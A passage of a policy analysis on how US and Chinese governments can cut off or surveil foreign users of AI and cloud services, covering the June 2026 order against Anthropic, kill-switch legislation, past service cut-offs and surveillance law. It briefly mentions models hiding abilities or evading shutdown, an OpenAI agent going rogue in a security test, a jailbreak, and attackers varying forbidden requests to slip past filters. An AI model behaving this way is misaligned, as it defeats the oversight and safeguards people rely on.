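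Unlike the export control law, IEEPA has an exemption, called the Berman Amendment, that stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers belong in this category. No court is known to have ruled on this. The exemption might protect some uses of a model and not others, because a text summary is more like a publication than an agent that operates a ministry's computers is.

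The Harvard Law Review essay calls IEEPA an even weaker basis than export controls for the June order, partly because OFAC has no direct equivalent of the private letter to one company. But that order was a worldwide ban on two products. Sanctions under IEEPA would be the more natural tool for cutting off one foreign official or agency from all American AI services, and a provider would have little prospect of resisting. Rudolph cites research for Congress that found most lawsuits against uses of IEEPA had failed.

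### Pressure without an order

The government is also a large customer, and can threaten a company's federal contracts if it keeps serving someone officials dislike. Rudolph lists this among the ways to cut off Europe, though he expects companies would challenge it in court. Earlier in 2026, officials used the government's buying power against Anthropic by trying to label it a "supply chain risk", and in June the company was still fighting the resulting Pentagon blacklisting in court. That dispute was about the government's own use of Claude. Officials are not publicly known to have used a contract threat to make an AI company drop a foreign customer.

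A government request can also affect customers abroad, even without a legal order, as the limited first release of GPT-5.6 showed. OpenAI had previewed the models to the government and given officials the names of the partners chosen for the release. In its announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and said it expected broader availability within weeks. Foreign customers outside the group had to wait for the new models but did not lose any service they already relied on. They had no order to challenge and could not tell what would have happened if OpenAI had refused the request.

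### The June executive order

President Trump had created a more formal process for such early access on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, sets out three steps. First, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may have to wait longer for access.

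Trump described the testing framework as voluntary and added that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models, so reports that call the testing compulsory are wrong about the text. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

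There is still good reason to doubt how voluntary the process is. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the developers as "voluntold". Trump also left the departments' existing legal powers untouched, so Lutnick was still able to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic later that month, despite Trump's assurance about licensing. A developer that declines to take part has to consider that example.

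The framework mostly delays foreign customers' access to new models. An agency abroad may wait while selected partners use a new model to find flaws in their systems, flaws that the agency's own systems may share. The order does not require the partners to be American, but it gives foreign governments no say in choosing them. It also gives the US government no new power to withdraw a model already on sale.

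### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill of 23 July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

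The possible grounds include at least 10 deaths, economic damage of at least $100 million, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026) explains in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. The sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test.

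None of these grounds would give officials an obvious way to single out a foreign ministry, though the ministry could still lose its service because of an incident in the United States. The definition of lost control is also broad, since many ordinary software faults involve risky actions that nobody intended. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would themselves endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access. But providers of hosted models can already stop the service, so the main change would be a clear legal power to make them do so.

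A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to document and assess the risks of advanced models before release, which would give foreign customers more information if the results became public. The Remote Access Security Act matters more to those customers because it could give another order like the one in June a much stronger legal basis. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

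### The November rule on remote computing

On 19 November 2026, BIS changed its approach to remote access for computing power but not for AI models. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so BIS did not have to declare remote use an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position without overturning it.

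The bureau also formally removed the export control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Foreign customers now have no published general rule they can check to see which AI models might need a licence. Officials can still decide case by case, as they did in June.

The November rule more directly affects governments that want to run AI on their own machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. A Brazilian ministry therefore needs a US licence to buy these chips for its own data centre,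 while an American cloud company that meets the conditions can import them without one and rent them to the ministry.

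## Would a government cut off an ally on purpose?

The United States has used sanctions to cut off named officials of an international court from American services. There is no public evidence that it has cut off an allied government's AI service to win a concession, but in June 2026 allied leaders saw how quickly it could do so. Earlier cut-offs of email, office software and satellite internet are the best guide to the risk, because those customers also depended on a foreign company. A government made the decision in one case, a cautious company in another, and a company's owner in a third.

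### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk 20 years in prison or a fine of $1 million, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

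Microsoft's account of who disconnected Khan has changed. In a statement to Danish media that month, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court since February about the process that led to the disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The statement did not make clear who had disconnected him.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, was more definite when British MPs questioned him on 10 February 2026. He said it was "the ICC's decision", and compared the court to Parliament's own IT department, which decides whether an MP's email works (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence* (2026)). Microsoft later said this testimony was inaccurate and corrected it. Chavez writes that the correction followed reports that the company had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose its service entirely. If those reports are right,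 the court may well have disabled the account itself, but it had little choice, because sanctions against one man had put the whole court's email at risk.

Weeks before the news about Khan, Microsoft had promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The Dutch software expert Bert Hubert told de Volkskrant that the company had done what it had said would never happen, NL Times reported. The promise covered only a shutdown of European operations, and Microsoft kept serving the International Criminal Court. The promise therefore did not protect a customer who was under sanctions himself but whose government or employer was not.

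The US extended the sanctions to eight judges and two deputy prosecutors during 2025. Reuters reported in September that Trump was considering sanctions on the entire court. Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law specialist at the University of Reading, expects that would halt its work. The sanctions on individuals slowed the prosecutor's office in the first few months but did not stop its investigations. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source package, though it still used other Microsoft services.

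This is the clearest example of a targeted order, in which a government chooses who will lose service. US officials chose Khan by name, for a political reason, and most of America's European allies are members of the ICC. But the US has never joined the court and has long disputed its authority over Americans and Israelis. Officials would face much stronger objections if they did the same to a Dutch ministry.

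### A refinery and a battlefield

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July over Russia's war in Ukraine, but the US had not ordered Microsoft to suspend services. Nayara runs about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Its staff lost Outlook and Teams, and the company complained that it could not reach its own data or use software it had fully paid for, The Week reported in *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

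Nayara turned to an Indian email provider and sued Microsoft, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Microsoft restored all services just before the Delhi High Court was due to hear the case, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025).

The suspension looks like over-compliance, where a company goes further than the law requires for fear of breaking it. EU sanctions apply to business done in the EU, so Microsoft's lawyers had some reason for caution. But the quick reversal suggests that the company could have kept serving Nayara.

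There is little sign that the loss of email reduced the refinery's output. Nayara cut back its operations, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The episode is awkward for European politicians who worry about American power, because European sanctions led an American company to cut off a customer in India.

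SpaceX limited Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine without a government order or sanction. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs the company, had told a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav in the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. The account comes from three unnamed people, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukrainian troops lost communications and the use of drones, and failed to surround the Russian positions.

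Musk reportedly ordered a Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022 because he feared nuclear escalation (Euromaidan Press, *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*). If the report is accurate, he made his own foreign policy decision while the US government was arming Ukraine. A promise from Washington never to cut off its allies would not have prevented the shutdown. The owner of an AI company could make a similar choice about a foreign army that uses its models.

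### The case that June was a kill switch

European politicians from parties that agree on little else treated the June order as proof that the danger was real. Grudler concluded that the US was willing to use its power. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament's largest group, said Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. In France, Jordan Bardella on the nationalist right called for support for the French AI company Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the radical left spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

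Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June, but added that it would be wrong to accept the dependence and fail to diversify (Gillies and Ma (2026), *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He also said he understood why the American authorities took the risks seriously, paNOW reported. Carney's argument is harder to rebut than Grudler's because it does not depend on American motives. A country with only one supplier is exposed to a safety order, a bankruptcy or a long technical failure as well as to a hostile government.

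Three days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, the French president Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi raised the possibility of a cut-off. Trump, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were at the lunch where Macron spoke. According to TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI*, Macron warned that if the US "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", it could damage American AI companies as well as European economies.

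Macron's immediate aim was to regain access to the models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks about letting "trusted partners" use them, and Macron also asked for closer cooperation between the governments' security agencies. He evidently expected France to keep relying on American models for some time.

Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Reuters that allies increasingly fear their reliance on American AI exposes them to economic coercion (The Next Web, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026)). Coercion here means threatening another government with a loss to make it change its policy. Fishman was describing allies' fears, and his remark is not evidence that US officials had made such a threat.

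### The case that it was not

In his cable of 16 July, Rubio told diplomats to argue that pausing "narrow uses" of a powerful new technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, is not a kill switch. He did not mention Anthropic or the June order. His argument is fairly convincing for pre-release testing but does not fit the June order, which covered every use of two models by every foreigner. Rubio also told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to oppose "so-called 'digital sovereignty'" measures. The cable is a set of talking points for selling American products, so it is weak evidence of what officials would do in a dispute with an ally.

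Reiners (2026) makes a better argument in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He calls the fears overblown and the June order a knee-jerk response to a jailbreak. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so with less harm to itself than by ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. But he thinks Europeans have grounds for complaint, because Washington has refused to guarantee their access.

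The fullest case comes from law professor Théodore Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*. IAPP, which calls itself policy neutral, published the article as an opinion piece, though The Next Web attributes his view to the association. Christakis starts from reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, he argues, they needed a legal power they could use at once. He finds no American law that clearly lets officials stop Americans from using an American model at home. The Defense Production Act, for instance, mainly lets officials make companies prioritise defence orders.

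That left export controls, which restrict supply to foreigners but not use by Americans at home. The US made the same distinction in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely. Christakis concludes that officials were content for everyone to lose access to the models and were not targeting foreigners.

Christakis notes that, according to the New York Times, some officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Such an error would explain the order without any plan against Europe. He still criticises the government for acting on undisclosed evidence and giving its allies no notice. He sees the affair as a problem of governance and of dependence on decisions made elsewhere.

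His argument is convincing about 12 June but fits the following months less well, when selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 long before ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use it. Officials may have found it easier to vet organisations at home. But ENISA is hardly a more dangerous user than a private American company, so security alone does not fully explain why the American organisations got access first.

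The most likely explanation is that US officials gave little thought to allies. That is less alarming than a plan to coerce them, but a foreign hospital or security agency loses the same service either way.

### Would it be worth the cost?

Milward told the British MPs that there was "very little argument" for cutting off an ally that buys so much American technology. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, written by three researchers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that American companies provide two-thirds of the EU's cloud services and that the US had a services surplus with the EU of nearly $123 billion in 2023. The researchers expect that even threatening to use a kill switch would be a far bigger escalation than tariffs and would drive European customers away. The EU could also retaliate against American companies.

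The Trump administration does sometimes take such consequences into account. Reiners points out that in 2025 it relaxed controls on sales of Nvidia chips to China because a strict ban would have sent customers to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. During the June ban, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, similarly argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that allies would not adopt American models if the US government kept restricting access without warning.

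This reasoning suggests that a long cut-off of a whole allied country is unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about individuals and small organisations. Disconnecting Khan cost Microsoft almost no revenue, although it did harm the company's reputation in Europe. Cutting off a judge, or an official who investigates American technology companies, would also cost little revenue. Politicians make the decision while the companies bear most of the cost, and in June the government accepted a worldwide shutdown of two American products.

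Trump has also threatened allies with measures that would hurt Americans. In January 2026 he said he would put tariffs on eight NATO members unless the US got Greenland, then backed away. When Milward argued that cutting off an ally made no economic sense, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied, "They were threatening to invade Greenland." The Greenland dispute suggests that the likely harm to Americans restrains Trump's actions more than his threats.

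### How a threat can work unused

A government can gain from a kill switch without using it, because a threat to use it can win concessions even if it is probably a bluff. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing American AI services would cost a country €10 billion, and that its government sees a 2 per cent chance that the US would carry out a threat to withdraw them. The expected loss is €200 million, so if that government cared only about money, it would give up anything worth less than that to remove the threat.

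Governments also worry that giving in once will invite more threats, so they are more stubborn than this calculation implies. But the events of June probably raised their estimate of the risk, because they showed that a cut-off can take effect within hours and that officials will tolerate the disruption.

The collapse of the Swiss bank MBaer shows how much harm even a proposal to cut off a company can do. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, which would have shut it out of the dollar system. The day after the proposal, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. Chavez notes that the Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble with the Swiss authorities, so the American proposal was not the only cause, but the timing suggests that it led the bank to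 give up its appeal.

The Trump administration also halted intelligence-sharing and weapons deliveries to Ukraine in early 2025, during a dispute with Kyiv over peace talks. CSIS traces much of the European talk of kill switches to that decision. It also describes US attempts to link tariff relief to lower EU fines on American technology companies. Together, these cases show that the administration is prepared to withhold something a partner badly needs and to use unrelated disputes as leverage. Neither involved shutting off a commercial AI service, but they support the fear of coercion better than anything that happened in June.

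AI models alone now give the US less leverage than email and cloud computing do. Customers who lost Fable 5 still had Opus 4.8, and could have used a European model or downloaded a Chinese one. A ministry that loses its cloud provider may be unable to reach its own files, the problem Nayara complained of. The gap will narrow as ministries let AI agents do more of their daily work, because replacing an agent that staff rely on takes longer than switching chatbots. A threat to cut off both American models and cloud services would already be very hard to resist.

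### What would show intent?

The strongest evidence that the US had cut off an ally to gain leverage would be an offer from US officials to restore the model in return for something unrelated to its safety, such as a lower fine for an American company. The choice of target would also be evidence. CSIS imagines the US asking cloud companies to cut off Denmark during a confrontation over Greenland. If Denmark lost its services while Sweden, with similar security and users, kept them, a technical explanation would be hard to believe.

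| Evidence of intent | ICC sanctions, 2025 | Order against Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials single out a target | Yes, they named Khan and ten colleagues | No, the order covered all foreigners |
| They give a political reason or make an unrelated demand | Yes, they objected to the court's arrest warrant | No known demand; they cited security |
| Comparable users keep the service | Yes, the rest of the court's staff | Not at first; approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 before foreign ones |

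How long a restriction lasts is also evidence of why it was imposed. Fable 5 returned worldwide as soon as Anthropic had a new filter, which supports the official explanation. If the government had kept foreigners off the model after that, the explanation would have looked like a pretext. The longer wait for Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because the order was not its only cause.

Protect Democracy and members of Congress have requested internal documents that could still change this assessment. Emails in which officials discussed trade or European technology rules while drafting the June order would be strong evidence of a hidden purpose. Chavez wants the US to name the legal authority behind any future cut-off of an ally, so that officials cannot present it as a company enforcing its own terms.

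The lack of a public demand is only moderate evidence that no one made one privately. An official can make a threat in a private meeting, and a government that gives in has good reason to keep quiet about it.

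## Can a provider's home government read what foreign customers send?

US and Chinese law both allow the government to make companies hand over foreigners' data and to forbid them to tell the customer. Leaked documents and company reports show that US agencies obtain a great deal of foreigners' data from American providers, while the Chinese government publishes almost nothing about its demands. Neither government is publicly known to have obtained a foreign ministry's conversations with an AI model, but such an order would normally stay secret.

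### Warrants for data held abroad

The US law that European politicians mention most is the CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it to settle a dispute that began in 2013, when Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the provider keeps it. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* explains that this duty applies to any provider with minimum contacts with the United States. It can therefore cover a European company that does business there.

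Investigators who want the content of messages need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. American prosecutors looking into bribes paid to a foreign health minister, for example, could seek the ministry's AI prompts from an American provider, even if the prompts were stored in Frankfurt.

A judge can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the warrant. A ministry that does not know about a warrant cannot contest it and has to rely on the provider to do so. The provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow the warrant on the grounds that it conflicts with another country's law, and can separately challenge the secrecy order. Chavez notes that Google challenged a secrecy order in a federal appeals court, and that under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should approach a business customer before its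 cloud company. But this guidance is internal policy and gives a foreign customer no right to be notified.

The European Union's 2023 e-evidence regulation similarly lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it is stored. The CLOUD Act is less unusual than European debate suggests. Foreign governments have more reason to worry about US intelligence law, because officials can use it without evidence of a crime.

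### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets and handling the data. A special court, which meets in secret, approved the rules for up to a year. Officials then picked the targets and sent directives to "electronic communication service providers", which had to help.

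The legal definition of such providers includes companies that store or process data for the public. A company that hosts a chatbot probably fits this definition, though no public ruling has established this. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the agencies collected the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year under Section 702, and that the government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results.

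Congress let the section lapse on 12 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. The surveillance did not stop, and it can continue until March 2027. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, explained that the court had renewed its approval in March and that existing approvals stay valid until they expire. A provider that refused to cooperate because of the lapse would probably lose its case. In 2008 the same court upheld directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had also expired, and it can hold a company that disobeys in contempt.

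Unless Congress revives the programme, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. This would protect a foreign student or journalist much better than Section 702 did, but it would do little for a ministry, because FISA defines "foreign power" to include any foreign government and its components. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap, if necessary.

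Companies may never reveal that they have received a FISA order, and a foreign target has almost no way to contest one. President Biden created a limited remedy in 2022 with Executive Order 14086. A person in the EU, Britain or a few other countries can complain through a national authority, and a review court inside the US Justice Department can order agencies to correct a violation. The court never tells the person whether any surveillance took place. Complainants must act for themselves, not for a government, so a ministry cannot use the procedure.

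Any president could withdraw this remedy, but in 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the transatlantic data agreement that depends on it. Philippe Latombe, the French MP who challenged the agreement, has an appeal pending.

### Executive Order 12333 and the Snowden documents

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs surveillance that US agencies carry out themselves, mostly outside the United States. They can tap a network abroad without a court's approval or a company's help. Microsoft points out that the order does not let agencies compel companies, and says it would refuse a request under the order to hand over personal data voluntarily.

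The best evidence of how the US used these powers comes from classified documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. The documents described PRISM, a programme that used Section 702 to collect emails, chats and files from nine American internet companies. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers. Their denial is consistent with the documents if the companies supplied data in response to directives.

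Snowden's documents also showed that the NSA and its British partner, GCHQ, had copied data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The companies had not encrypted all of this traffic, and Google later sped up its work to encrypt it. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court cited US surveillance when it struck down two successive agreements on sending Europeans' data to America.

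The documents are strong evidence that US agencies used both powers on a large scale, but they predate today's AI services. PRISM is the closest parallel for an AI customer, because the provider has to decrypt each request before a model can answer it.

### What the companies have admitted

Microsoft reported that it received fewer than 500 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. US law allows companies to publish these figures only as ranges. The account total counts each of a person's accounts separately, does not show where the users lived, and includes accounts affected by orders that may have produced nothing.

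The figures for criminal cases are more exact. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 requests worldwide for the data of business and public-sector customers, and had to disclose content in 45 cases. In three of these, it gave US law enforcement content that a non-US customer had stored outside the United States. One of the three cases involved a customer in the EU or one of its close trading partners. In the first half of 2024, Microsoft made only one such disclosure, which involved a customer outside Europe. None of the 45 disclosures from late 2025 involved content from Azure, the cloud platform on which Microsoft also offers AI models.

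Ordinary users are more exposed than government ministries to data demands from a provider's home government. In the same six months of 2025, American investigators served Microsoft with 115 warrants for the content of personal accounts stored outside the United States.

On 10 June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's consent. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he replied, according to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, adding that it had never happened. He was describing a legal duty, although his answer is often presented as proof that the US reads French data.

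French MPs pressed the companies again in May 2026, in a sworn hearing that Latombe chaired. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records three different answers:

- Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that the company had never disclosed data from a European public administration. She knew of one private company affected in three years.
- Arnaud David of AWS said that no request had led it to give the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. He said this included secret requests.
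- Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said that US law let the company publish only broad ranges for FISA, and that its French staff knew nothing more precise.

Latombe remarked sarcastically that if everyone was right, the CLOUD Act and FISA must be useless, and his doubt is partly justified. The executives' statements are decent evidence about criminal warrants, where they match the published figures. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence orders, because a company may not be allowed to tell its staff in Paris what orders it has received in the United States.

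### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. People who obstruct them can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted.

Other laws are more specific about data. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical help. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when these agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but they don't need an independent court's permission. The same law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official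 permission. A European who sued a Chinese AI company in a European court might therefore never get the records needed to prove the case.

Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. The telecoms company Huawei, which faced the same suspicion over its network equipment, commissioned an opinion in 2018 from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm concluded that no Chinese law allowed the government to make Huawei plant back doors. Defenders of the law also stress the words "in accordance with law" and another article that requires the agencies to respect people's rights.

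Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the security agencies and no independent court to protect it. His argument is the stronger one, since American technology companies have fought their government's demands in open court several times and no Chinese company is known to have done so. But Article 7 is often read too broadly. It creates a general duty to help when asked, not a standing instruction to send foreigners' data to Beijing.

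### DeepSeek's servers and what is known about them

It is easier for the Chinese authorities to obtain data from customers of DeepSeek's own app or website than for the American authorities to obtain it from AWS customers in Frankfurt, because DeepSeek's data goes straight to China. IAPP explains that DeepSeek has no European subsidiary that receives the data first. A Chinese company controls the data from the moment of collection, and DeepSeek's current privacy policy identifies it as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence (DeepSeek, 2026).

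Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek's earlier privacy policy disclosed where it stored data. IAPP writes that the December 2024 version did not, and that the company added a clear statement for European users in February 2025. But Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's advice to businesses from January, already reported that all personal data was on servers in China. Either way, since early 2025 DeepSeek has openly acknowledged that it stores data there. The policy that Ropes & Gray examined also let the company use prompts to train its models, and use personal data to meet its legal obligations or "perform tasks in the public interest".

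Some of this is normal for the industry. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) notes that ChatGPT and Claude collect a similar amount of data to DeepSeek, and that OpenAI has also faced investigations in the EU. American providers comply with legal demands as well. The main difference is who can make those demands and who can check them.

There is little evidence that the Chinese state has received DeepSeek users' data. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States. The researchers saw no such transfer when they tested logins in North America. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance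 apparatus, but offered no public proof.

### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days after it topped the app charts in January 2025. Some told their staff not to use it, while data protection authorities acted on behalf of the general public.

| Place and date | Measure | Main grounds | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 30 January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek gave inadequate answers about its data use and denied that EU law applied to it | No end date; no withdrawal publicly known |
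| Taiwan, 31 January 2025 | Ban for government bodies and critical infrastructure | Leaks and transfers of data to China | No end date; no withdrawal publicly known |
| Australia, 4 February 2025 | Removal from federal government devices | Wide data collection and exposure to orders from a foreign government | No end date; no withdrawal publicly known |
| South Korea, 15 February 2025 | Suspension of new downloads | Breaches of privacy law | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 after changes |
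| Germany, 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Unlawful transfers to China, where users lack effective legal remedies | The decision on removal passed to Apple and Google |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Ban in the state administration | Storage in China and companies' duty to help the Chinese state | No end date; no withdrawal publicly known |

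In December 2025 the US Congress also told the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

None of these governments published proof that Chinese officials had read users' conversations. They acted because of the legal risk, or because DeepSeek had broken privacy rules or would not answer questions. South Korea's regulator came closest to documenting a suspicious flow of data, but the recipient was a private company. The regulator found that DeepSeek had breached users' privacy by sending their prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company belonging to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said this was to improve its service and stopped it in April 2025.

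South Korea is also the only country in the table where DeepSeek is known to have regained access by changing its practices. A regulator can accept a better privacy notice or a halt to unauthorised transfers, but DeepSeek cannot offer Australia or Taiwan an exemption from Chinese intelligence law, so their objection is likely to last as long as the data goes to China. That objection does not apply to a copy of a DeepSeek model that a ministry downloads and runs on its own machines.

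### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A judge approves each criminal warrant for content; under Section 702, a secret court approved the rules but not each target | Security agencies approve their own demands |
| Disclosure | Companies publish counts, in broad ranges for intelligence orders | No comparable figures |
| Redress for foreigners | Providers can go to court; people in some countries can complain to a review court | No effective remedy known against the security agencies |
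| Known cases | Mass collection in the Snowden documents; a few business customers in Microsoft's reports | Allegations about AI apps, without public proof |

A foreign customer has more legal protection in the American system than in the Chinese one, although much of it depends on the provider's willingness to challenge government demands and on an executive order that a president can revoke. More American cases are known, partly because leaks, lawsuits and company reports reveal them, while equivalent Chinese cases could easily remain hidden. American companies also hold far more of the world's data, so their government has more to ask for. The larger number of known cases therefore does not mean that the US is more likely to read a given ministry's data.

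The US government makes the same complaint about China that Europeans make about the US. In a cable of 18 February 2026, Rubio accused China of using technology projects abroad to gain data "for surveillance and strategic leverage", according to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*. He also used the cable to tell American diplomats to oppose laws in other countries that would keep data within their borders.

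### What an AI service adds

Governments had these worries about email and cloud storage long before they used chatbots, but a foreign agency could learn more from a provider of AI services. An archive mostly contains finished documents, whereas a negotiator who asks a model to compare three fallback positions reveals what her government might concede and which points it does not understand before it has written anything down.

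AI agents increase the exposure. An agent that handles a minister's correspondence needs passwords or access tokens for the minister's mailbox and files. The provider's logs may then contain documents that the ministry had kept only on its own servers. If the logs also include the tokens, anyone who obtains the logs could try to enter the ministry's systems directly. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found secret keys and chat histories among more than a million log entries in a DeepSeek database that was open to the internet.

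A provider could reduce the risk by deleting all traffic immediately, but this makes misuse harder to detect, which is why Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that a filter will miss if it examines each request alone. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a state espionage campaign may look harmless until someone compares many conversations.

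By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open material that automated systems flagged, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. These rules limit what staff can read, but they don't protect customers from a court, because Anthropic keeps data for longer when the law requires it. US investigators can ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, so the usual deletion date may not apply.

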